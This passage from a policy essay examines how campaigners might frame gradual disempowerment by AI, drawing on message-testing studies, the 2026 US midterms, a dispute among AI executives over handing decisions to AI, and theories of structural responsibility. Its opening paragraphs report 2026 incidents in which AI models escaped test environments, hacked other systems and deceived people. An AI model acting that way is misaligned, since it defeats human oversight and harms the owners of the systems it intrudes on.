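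Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model made by OpenAI had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident and reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect", probably because listeners have to trust the person who gives a warning, while an incident has already happened. But the firm didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and the second script also included an admission that AI risk can sound like science fiction, which may have helped. Engagious doesn't report who paid for the research, how many people took part or how large the effect was.

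Another change between the rounds is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. The argument that "AI is dehumanizing" did much better than "AI is making people dumber." The second argument did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about children. A campaign about lost influence may face the same difficulty. A resident whose benefits arrive sooner has no obvious reason to feel less powerful, and someone who asks a chatbot for voting advice may feel better informed.

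The Hugging Face incident was not the only one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed a case that summer, within roughly a week of each other, in which models got out of a test environment and into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. These were focusing events involving well-known companies.

Yet most of the people in Engagious' groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident until the moderators told them about it. A focusing event can evidently reach journalists and officials well before it reaches most voters, so campaigners may have to tell voters about it.

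Such incidents also direct attention to the danger of an AI system escaping human control, and make that danger easier to believe in. No system escaped control at the benefits office, where for most of the six years the software did what the city had asked. Engagious tested support for government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", none of which would have preserved the council's influence. Another of its proposals, to give citizens more say over data centres, does at least concern who gets to decide.

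### Billionaires, corporations and foreign rivals

*UK Compass*, by the consultancies Diffusion and CPS Insights (2026), uses a survey of 2,911 British adults from late 2025. The pollster YouGov collected the data. Asked to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth, 63.5% chose reining in billionaires and 27.1% chose supporting business.

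| Party people would vote for | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

The consultancies conclude that a campaign for AI regulation could use this language to unite left-wing Green voters with Reform UK's right-wing populist voters. They may be right, but the question as they quote it doesn't mention AI. It also gives respondents no way to support the same regulation without the language about billionaires, so the answers can't show what that language adds. A Reform voter who distrusts billionaires might still oppose a new AI regulator, especially if it is set up by a government they also distrust.

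Another part of the survey came closer to isolating the effect of naming an opponent. The consultancies split the sample at random into three groups and asked each, in different wording, how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. In the neutral version, 53% said it was very or extremely important. Adding "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" raised this to 63%, while adding "before China does" produced 55%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. But the two additions differ in more than the country they name, since the first is about dependence and the second is about a race.

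*UK Compass* also reports that the American version appealed strongly to Green voters and the Chinese version put them off. People who recalled voting Green in 2024 made up about 6% of the sample, so only about 55 of them were given each version. The 20-point rise under the American version is suggestive, but the 8-point fall under the Chinese version could easily be chance.

The smallest change of wording, adding "US" before "AI technology companies", lowered the companies' net favourability (the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) from −24 to −33. So naming a nationality can make people like companies less, but as in Jones's climate experiment, that doesn't show that they will support a different policy.

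Diffusion and CPS Insights played people five messages and asked them to rate each from 0 to 100, both while listening and afterwards. A message about copyright, which blamed technology firms led by American billionaires for using creative work without consent, was rated highest afterwards, at 75.4. A proposal for an independent AI regulator came second, at 72.7. The consultancies describe the regulator as that message's main character, so it has something like a hero and no obvious villain. A message about innovation and growth, which named nobody, came last, at 67.1.

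The consultancies conclude that messages work best when they name an actor, a concrete harm and a remedy. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on five messages, all on different subjects. The ratings people gave while listening are also hard to interpret. When the copyright message called the practice "robbery", ratings rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds, which *UK Compass* treats as a success. When the message about workers accused global corporations of wanting to replace British staff, ratings in two groups fell below 50. *UK Compass* treats this as a success too, arguing that people were rejecting the corporations' plan and not the message. Both readings could be right, but the ratings can't test whether naming a villain works if a rise and a fall both count as evidence that it does.

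In the United States, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, tested more than 1,000 short political videos between January 2025 and March 2026. The firm reports in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* that videos with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The report's sample script accuses "mega-corporations" of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have liked the accusation, the promised benefits or both.

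Blue Rose measured support for a party, but people can prefer a party without wanting a particular law. AI was also still a minor issue for most voters, ranking 29th of 39 issues in the firm's January 2026 survey, although it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

### What made legislators click

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023) reports the oldest of these tests and the only one on politicians. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or just background on the think tank. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

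The stories emailed to legislators' offices included competition between the United States and China, and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. According to a summary in The Living Library, a story increased engagement by 30% compared with background information alone. This increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the background email, 13 would have engaged with a story. Expert information increased engagement about as much. In an article for LSE (2024), the researchers write that legislators of both parties engaged as much with ethical harms as with economic competitiveness.

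The result of the email experiment is encouraging for anyone with an ethical concern about AI, but a click takes a legislator's office very little effort. The experiment also came before the industry's large campaign funds and the incidents of 2026, so legislators who have since taken a side may respond differently. Schiff's later comparison of social media with the agenda of Congress was less encouraging, because public attention to the ethics of AI didn't seem to influence policymakers.

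### What the tests left out

None of these six tests used a story about people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. The table lists the closest message in each test and shows whether the test varied the villain separately from everything else.

| Test | Closest message to gradual disempowerment | How the villain or opponent varied |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Fewer jobs and lower wages | "Tech tycoons" appear in two statements, with different predictions and promises |
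| Trippenbach and colleagues | Existential risk | Not separately: the themes describe different harms |
| Engagious | People using AI to gain control over others | Not separately: an incident replaced executives' warnings |
| Diffusion and CPS Insights | Keeping AI under human control | Almost separately: one question added only "US" to "AI technology companies" |
| Blue Rose Research | Mass unemployment | Not separately: the sample script adds guarantees of jobs, health care and housing |
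| Schiff and Schiff | None | Not separately: the stories are about different subjects |

The British message about keeping AI under human control was a poor substitute because it warned of "runaway risks", which resembles the takeover scenario. People rated it lowest of the five messages while they listened, though it did better on reflection. One focus group participant dismissed the danger, saying "you can just turn it off". That is a fair reply to a story about a rogue machine, but it doesn't work for the benefits office, where by year 6 switching off the software would have stopped everyone's payments.

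The focus groups also produced the evidence most relevant to gradual disempowerment. In April 2026, Diffusion and CPS Insights spoke to 48 people in five groups and traced how each participant got from a concrete topic to a value they cared about. Those who talked about AI in general, or about machines outpacing people, tended to end up fearing the loss of "agency over my life" and doubting that anyone would act, while those who talked about the rich and powerful tended to want institutions to do something.

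The consultancies advise campaigners to name an opponent so that people turn their fear into a demand. Their evidence can't support that advice on its own, because nobody tested whether giving the resigned participants an opponent would change their response. The link could also run the other way, since people who already believe that institutions can act have more reason to look for someone to act against. Of the 48 participants, only nine were clearly resigned, 13 clearly wanted action and 26 were mixed. One researcher made these judgements, using an AI model as a cross-check. Still, the result suggests that people who hear gradual disempowerment described as a process that nobody controls may agree and then give up.

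### AI in the 2026 midterms

When Battiston and colleagues ran their survey in late 2024, AI hardly featured in party programmes in Europe or the United States. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties were campaigning on it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes campaigns about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres.

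Jobs and children were also the strongest themes in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Data centres also appeal to campaigners because they are a local, physical part of a global technology. Each one has an owner, and residents can ask the local council to refuse it permission.

Other stories were about who gains from AI. Senator Sanders and his staff had blamed technology billionaires since 2025, and Blue Rose's sample script shows how Democrats could use the same villains. The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, presented China as the rival that would benefit if the United States slowed down. In Engagious' groups, some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them still supported a binding international agreement, so worry about a foreign rival doesn't always make people oppose rules.

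Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters had many concerns besides AI. Even alongside Blue Rose's experiments, the result doesn't show that stories about AI moved voters. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups in favour of AI safety did well. The safety groups may have had better stories, or they may have backed candidates who were going to win anyway.

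The best-known federal proposals came before the election. In September, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* described three:

- The FRONTIER Act, which has supporters in both parties, would establish oversight of advanced AI models.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until safety rules were in place.
- Sanders said he would introduce a bill of his own to pause AI development.

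These proposals followed the summer's incidents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction. The timing doesn't show that those events led to the proposals. Sanders had been attacking AI companies for almost a year, and a bill with supporters in both parties usually takes time to negotiate. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so it is too early to say what the election changed.

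All three proposals deal with the development of powerful models. A pause might slow gradual disempowerment by delaying more capable AI, but the benefits office could have reached year 6 with software already on sale.

At the same time, some AI companies were telling a story without a villain. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

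Alcohol and gambling companies also attribute harms to complex causes, but usually to argue against regulation, whereas the AI leaders did so to ask for it. That makes it more credible that they believe this explanation, though it also lets each company avoid saying why it doesn't slow down first.

At least one official focused on a single company. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic must pause its planned share offering until somebody could investigate the whistleblower's claims, according to The Next Web. Anthropic declined to comment on his post and went public in November.

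### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026, companies began arguing over a slow transfer of power to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a debate about whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to the report, some Anthropic employees thought that humanity would eventually hand over decisions and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

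Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both spoke in favor of keeping people in charge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes their warnings about a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control". Neither named Anthropic, but an Axios article presented their remarks as a reply to the company's vision.

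Amodei denied the charge the same day, writing, "No, I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will'" to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He called the suggestion absurd and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and the Straits Times noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

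*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused his rivals of taking positions based on "vibes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. Within a day, the debate about what humanity should do had also become a debate about which chief executive was sincere.

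CBS News had explained the idea of a gradual loss of control to general news readers in October, without naming a culprit. The November dispute, which centred on a named company, seems to have attracted more coverage, with articles in several countries in two days. But Anthropic had gone public only the week before in a record share offering, which made almost anything about it newsworthy. Public quarrels between famous executives also attract coverage, and "surrendering free will" is a more dramatic phrase than anything in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. We can't tell how much of the attention came from having somebody to accuse.

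In Stone's terms, the dispute also moved the explanation for the transfer of power from a complex cause towards an intentional one, because people were now arguing about whether Anthropic's leaders wanted that transfer. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues holds even if every executive in the dispute sincerely wants to keep humans in charge.

In his reply, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it carry out particular tasks. His examples of such tasks, according to an Axios account reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses to limit the disruption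 to jobs and AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

Castro observes that the AI industry increasingly struggles to keep the two questions apart. They were hard to separate in the benefits office because the manager handed tasks to software one at a time and the council never voted to let software govern. The councillors would probably have agreed with Amodei that it shouldn't, but a rule against handing over government wouldn't have specified which of those tasks the manager should keep.

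## What naming a culprit does to the remedy

A rule about which tasks a benefits office must leave to people would apply to every city and every supplier. Someone who has just heard that an AI company wants humanity to surrender its free will is unlikely to think of such a rule, because it doesn't answer the accusation the way fining the company, suing it or breaking it up would.

### From villain to remedy

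The moral of a policy story is its remedy, which gives purpose to what the characters do, as Shanahan and colleagues explain. A remedy that leaves the villain alone therefore fits the story poorly. People who blame an AI company have reason to ask for fines, liability or a break-up, while those who blame competition have reason to ask for rules that bind all companies, taxes on automation, or laws that reserve some jobs and decisions for people. Readers in Di Tella and Rodrik's factory experiment similarly asked for import restrictions far more often when production had moved abroad.

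The remedy does not always match the named culprit, though. Sanders's staff blamed named billionaires but also proposed a 32-hour week, which would apply to employers nobody had accused. The states that sued Meta accused only that company of deceit, but negotiated terms that become stricter if its rivals adopt similar ones. Naming a villain makes some remedies easier to think of and justify, but the people drafting the law can still choose others.

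### Four remedies at the benefits office

A remedy for the council's loss of influence passes the replacement test, and so is worth having, if it would still work after a competitor took over the software firm's contract.

**Company liability** makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes. A court order against one firm does little once that firm has gone, but a general rule would also bind its competitor. It is hard to decide what counts as harm. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, let people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. Nobody at the benefits office has suffered any of these. Even if the firm had to pay for every wrongful refusal, it might not owe much, because the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. Liability would protect the council only if suppliers were also liable for other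 failures, such as not implementing a lawful policy change within three months. Any firm that wanted the contract would then need software that a council could redirect.

**Breaking up large firms** would help a city that has only one possible supplier, because the council could then pick one whose software is easier to change. Smaller firms would also have less money for lobbying against limits on automation. But they would still sell automation, and competition between them would probably make it cheaper. The ministry's grant would then fall further, and caseworkers would be even harder to afford.

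**A tax on automation** would apply to whichever firm held the contract. Suppose an automated office costs €2 million a year, all of it for software, and an office with caseworkers costs €5 million. The grant is €2 million, so a city that keeps its caseworkers has to find another €3 million. A 50% tax on software raises the cost of the automated office to €3 million. If the ministry raises the grant to match, the gap falls to €2 million. Closing it would take a 150% tax. If the ministry leaves the grant at €2 million, the tax only makes every city poorer. The tax also carries a risk for society as a whole, since a government that depends on it for revenue is in a similar position to one that depends on oil.

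**A legal right to a human decision** would also outlast the firm, because it depends on the kind of decision, not the supplier. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people such a right, with exceptions, when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The word "alone" weakens this right, because a hurried signature could pass for a human decision, and by year 2 caseworkers were already accepting most of the software's recommendations. However, in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By year 6, six caseworkers couldn't have reviewed a whole city's claims, however conscientious they were. The right would help the council only if the ministry also paid for enough people who understood the cases. It would then help a great deal, because the council could tell them about its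 new policy for carers.

The last two remedies pass the test more easily than the first two, but both depend on the grant. Changing the formula would do more than any of these four remedies, but a campaign against an AI company probably wouldn't ask for it.

### Reasons to name a culprit

The replacement test is most persuasive when applied to people who have little room to choose. McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, argues that social structures penalise some choices more than others without forcing anyone to act in a particular way, and that powerful people and organisations can better withstand the penalties. A landlord who campaigns for tenants' rights may lose some income, while a tenant who does so may get a bad reference and struggle to find the next flat. McKeown concludes that responsibility should centre on those with more "elbow room".

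By that standard, the finance minister bears more responsibility than the office manager, because the minister could pay for caseworkers everywhere by cutting other spending. An account that treats the two as equally constrained is inaccurate, even if it sounds fair.

"The system" can also be an excuse. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who died in 2006, described four ways in which people avoid responsibility for a structural harm. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, lists them, and it is easy to imagine each at the benefits office:

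- **No choice.** The manager says that the budget made every decision.
- **No connection.** A resident says that one person's welcome for faster payments changed nothing.
- **More immediate duties.** A councillor says that constituents with leaking roofs come first.
- **Not my job.** The software firm says that protecting democracy is up to the government.

Each excuse may be partly true, and the manager's is mostly true. Mechanize's founders used the first excuse to defend their company. Naming people and their decisions lets others check whether they had a choice.

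Another argument for naming culprits is that liability can affect far more firms than the one in court. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, imagine that Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join and destroy it. Each could say that the house would have burned anyway, but the law holds both liable. By this reasoning, a company can't escape liability by pointing out that a rival would have done the same harm. If courts apply the principle consistently, every company in the industry has a reason to change, including those nobody has sued.

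Barry and Ferracioli also think that blaming Nike made it easier for anti-sweatshop activists to mobilise ordinary shoppers, who were wearing the company's shoes. They suggest that severe poverty gets less attention than sweatshops partly because no identifiable group of companies seems to be at fault. Their account is a plausible interpretation of one campaign rather than a measured effect, but it fits the evidence that stories with villains spread further. AI companies have a similar link with the public, since more than a billion people use their products.

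### How blame can backfire

The same campaign also shows the limits of punishment. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, noted that anti-sweatshop activists rarely called for a factory to close, because two more were likely to open elsewhere. The owners had a defence much like the office manager's. They were close to bankruptcy, exporters were pressing them to deliver cheaply, and a rival would take the order if they raised wages. Young thought it was right to punish owners who broke the law, but that doing so left the next owner under the same pressure.

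Blame can also make opponents harder to deal with. Researchers expect the devil shift, in which opponents exaggerate each other's malice and power, to obstruct negotiation and compromise. *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020) reviews the evidence on the devil shift. The original 1987 study of American land use found that opponents distrusted each other's motives, but only partly supported the idea that they exaggerate each other's power. A later study of Indonesian water policy found both. A comparison of nine Swiss policy disputes found the devil shift more often among interest groups and parties than among state officials.

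Nilsson and colleagues' own study is about Swedish policy on wolves, bears, lynx, wolverines and golden eagles. Since 2009, politicians and interest groups with opposing views have made decisions together on regional committees. The researchers surveyed committee members between 2013 and 2017 and found that working with opponents in this way did not reduce the devil shift. The devil shift was also stronger between groups defined by shared beliefs than between groups defined by a shared identity, such as being hunters. A coalition that forms around a belief about AI companies might therefore be especially prone to it.

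None of this proves that accusations cause the devil shift, because the researchers observed existing disputes and did not vary what people heard. Defeat may matter more than accusations. In a survey of people involved in New York's fracking debate, *The Space Between* links misjudgements of others' influence most closely to having lost a policy fight and holding relatively extreme views. It would still be risky for a campaign to call a company wicked and assume that it can negotiate with it later.

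A campaign may accuse people whose support it needs. Young observed that people who feel blamed look for somebody else to blame or for an excuse, and that both are easy to find when many others did contribute. Amodei partly followed this pattern when he answered the Axios report in November by criticising his rivals. The AI executives who have asked governments for restraint might support a common rule, but they would find it harder to ally themselves with people who call them traitors to humanity.

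Finally, an accusation may weaken trust in the government that has to provide the remedy. Pralle and Thorson (2026), in *The Effects of Policy Success Versus Failure Narratives*, showed people a short TikTok-style news video about the success or failure of one of three public policies. Both kinds of story made the issue seem more important, but the failure stories also made people more cynical about the government's ability to deal with it.

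An earlier pilot suggests how large the effect is. For *Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (2024), Thorson and Pralle gave 398 Americans a news article about child health, education or the environment, with "Success" or "Failure" stamped across a picture of Congress. Readers of the failure articles had less trust in the government to handle the issue, by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. They did not think the issue more important than readers of the success articles did, and were no more willing to help an organisation working on it. The pilot had no group without an article, so it couldn't show whether both kinds of story made the issue seem more important, as they did in the 2026 experiment.

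These stories described failed policies, not villains, so accusing a private company might not have the same effect. Accusing the finance ministry probably would. Residents who conclude that the ministry is hopeless have little reason to ask it for a better formula, and only the ministry can provide one.

### Responsibility without guilt

Young wanted to ask a great deal of people without accusing them. She began with clothes because the chain between shopper and worker is long. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, bought clothes from an American importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which divided the work among several factories, and some of them sent pieces out to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Workers often received less than 6% of the retail price.

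Young used the term "liability model" for the usual way of assigning responsibility, which is to find someone who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly and blame that person. She kept it for cases such as a manager who has workers beaten. She added a social connection model for structural injustice, in which social structures leave large groups of people open to domination or deprivation while others gain. Under this model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they broke no rule and meant no harm.

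Her model differs from liability in five ways. It does not clear most people by singling out a few. It allows criticism of conditions that everyone treats as normal, such as a grant that assumes automation, whereas liability requires a departure from what is normal. It is mainly about what people should do next. Each person bears part of the responsibility, although nobody can measure each person's share of the harm. And people can meet the responsibility only by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying a brand won't change a factory.

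In 2005 Young mentioned power as a reason why some people should do more than others, but left the details for later. According to Mathias Risse's review, her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), uses four criteria: how much power people have over the problem, how privileged they are and so how easily they could change their habits, what interest they have in a solution, and how well they can organise with others (collective ability). The table applies these criteria to the benefits office.

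| Actor | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance ministry** | Sets every city's grant | Keeps the savings | Weak while spending falls | Can bring all cities together | Pay for caseworkers in the formula |
| **City council** | Can refuse a contract, but not for long | Avoided a tax rise | Strong, since its votes no longer count | High, if cities act jointly | Press the ministry with other cities |
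| **Software firm** | Decides how easily clients can change the rules | Earns the renewals | Weak unless clients ask | Could agree a standard with competitors | Make the software easy to redirect |
| **Office manager** | Small | Has a shorter backlog | Mixed | Can compare notes with other managers | Warn the council before each new step |
| **Residents** | Small individually | Most get paid faster | Strong among carers | Moderate, through carers' groups | Collect refusals and publish the pattern |

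Residents are in the table because Young thought victims share the responsibility too. Responsibility in her model isn't blame, so including residents doesn't mean they are at fault. Carers know which claims the office refuses, and they have the strongest reason to keep going. Young added that victims often can't act without support from people in safer positions.

Two criticisms of the model affect the table. Barry and Ferracioli find Young's guidance too vague, and worry that everyone will be responsible in general and nobody in particular. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, replies that a political problem calls for judgement rather than a formula, and that the four criteria at least tell people what to consider. That is a fair defence, but the vagueness is still a practical weakness, because a campaign needs somebody to do something by a certain date. The ministry's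 row suggests such a demand, but the residents' row is much less definite.

The other criticism is about who belongs in the table. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, by Mattias Gunnemyr, argues that taking part in an unjust structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A distant city may have played no part in what happened at the office but still have experienced caseworkers it could lend. A resident who filled in an online form did take part, but can do almost nothing to help. For someone looking for a remedy, the ability to help is a better guide than participation.

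### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagreed with Young in her foreword to Young's last book. Nussbaum argued that if someone has a duty to act and doesn't, then once the time for acting has passed, "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". If responsibility covered only future action, that person would escape blame year after year.

One reply is that Young meant her kind of responsibility to work like the word "tomorrow", which always points ahead. Smyth accepts that this is consistent, but doubts that human beings could live by it. Kind homeowners who are told that they contribute to a housing system that makes people homeless will probably feel ashamed, even if they are also told that nobody blames them. Smyth thinks people offer Young's four excuses to get rid of such feelings. He also sees no psychological or social difference between blaming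 people and criticising them, and Young allowed criticism of those who do too little.

Guljar defends Young in three ways. Guilt and shame often make people withdraw or blame others, so asking what they could help to build may motivate them better. Public pressure can hold powerful people to account whether or not they feel guilty. Organised groups, such as unions, can force the unwilling to act. Guljar would also allow sanctions meant to change a structure, such as a court order to reform an institution or a ban on certain executives holding office. The court order is a good example, but the ban is less convincing because an executive who loses a career is unlikely to care whether the purpose was punishment or reform.

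The second and third replies show that Young's model allows for pressure, but they don't really answer Nussbaum's point that the person who refuses has done something wrong. She seems to be right about that. Beck (2020) agrees with Young that structural injustice needs a new idea of responsibility, but rejects her strict separation of responsibility from guilt. Responsibility can come first and guilt later. A minister who didn't foresee the effect of the grant formula has a duty to repair it. Once the minister has seen the evidence and had a fair chance to act, doing nothing is a decision for which others can blame the minister.

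### Naming decisions without alleging malice

This suggests a way to tell the story that lies between an anonymous process and a villain. The narrator names who decided what, explains the effect and says who can change it, but makes no claim about bad motives without evidence. A campaigner could describe year 6 in any of these ways:

- **Nobody named:** "Changes in funding and technology have reduced the council's influence over payments."
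- **A villain:** "The finance ministry is robbing carers to save money."
- **A decision named:** "In year 4 the finance ministry set every city's grant at the cost of an automated office. Cities can no longer afford caseworkers, so the council's vote for carers changed almost nothing. The minister can correct the formula in the next budget."

The third version is the most accurate and the only one that mentions the remedy. It is also the longest and probably the least likely to spread.

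No experiment seems to have compared these three kinds of message, so the evidence that the third persuades people is indirect. Bilotta and colleagues found that blame helps politicians more than plain insults do, which is encouraging, although many of the blaming tweets may have implied bad motives as well. It is also encouraging that Baccini and colleagues found demand for action on automation without any villain.

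Some evidence also suggests that a fairer picture of opponents makes cooperation easier. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) found that both sides in the American debate on affirmative action overestimated how extreme the other was. Adversaries who saw each other's actual views were more optimistic about negotiating than those who saw only the views they had assumed. More recently, *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide*, in Neuroscience News, described research in which Democrats and Republicans overestimated how many of their opponents approve of obvious wrongs such as theft. Correcting the mistake made them more interested in working together. These results show that a campaign without accusations might find more people willing to talk, but they don't show that it would win a vote.

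In Pralle and Thorson's experiment, success stories also made an issue seem more important, without the extra cynicism about government. So a campaigner could follow the account of the formula with the example of a city where the council's decisions still change what people receive because the national government pays for caseworkers. Readers would learn that governments can solve the problem as well as cause it.

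Listeners may still hear an accusation, since Knobe's results suggest that many will assume the minister intended any harm the minister foresaw. The narrator can reduce this risk by explaining that the ministry wanted to lower spending, and by saying whether anyone had warned it. If documents show that officials knew cities would lose control and hid it, the narrator should say that too, because leaving out a real culprit would be as misleading as inventing one. If the minister receives the evidence and keeps the formula for another budget, campaigners can truthfully make that accusation in public.
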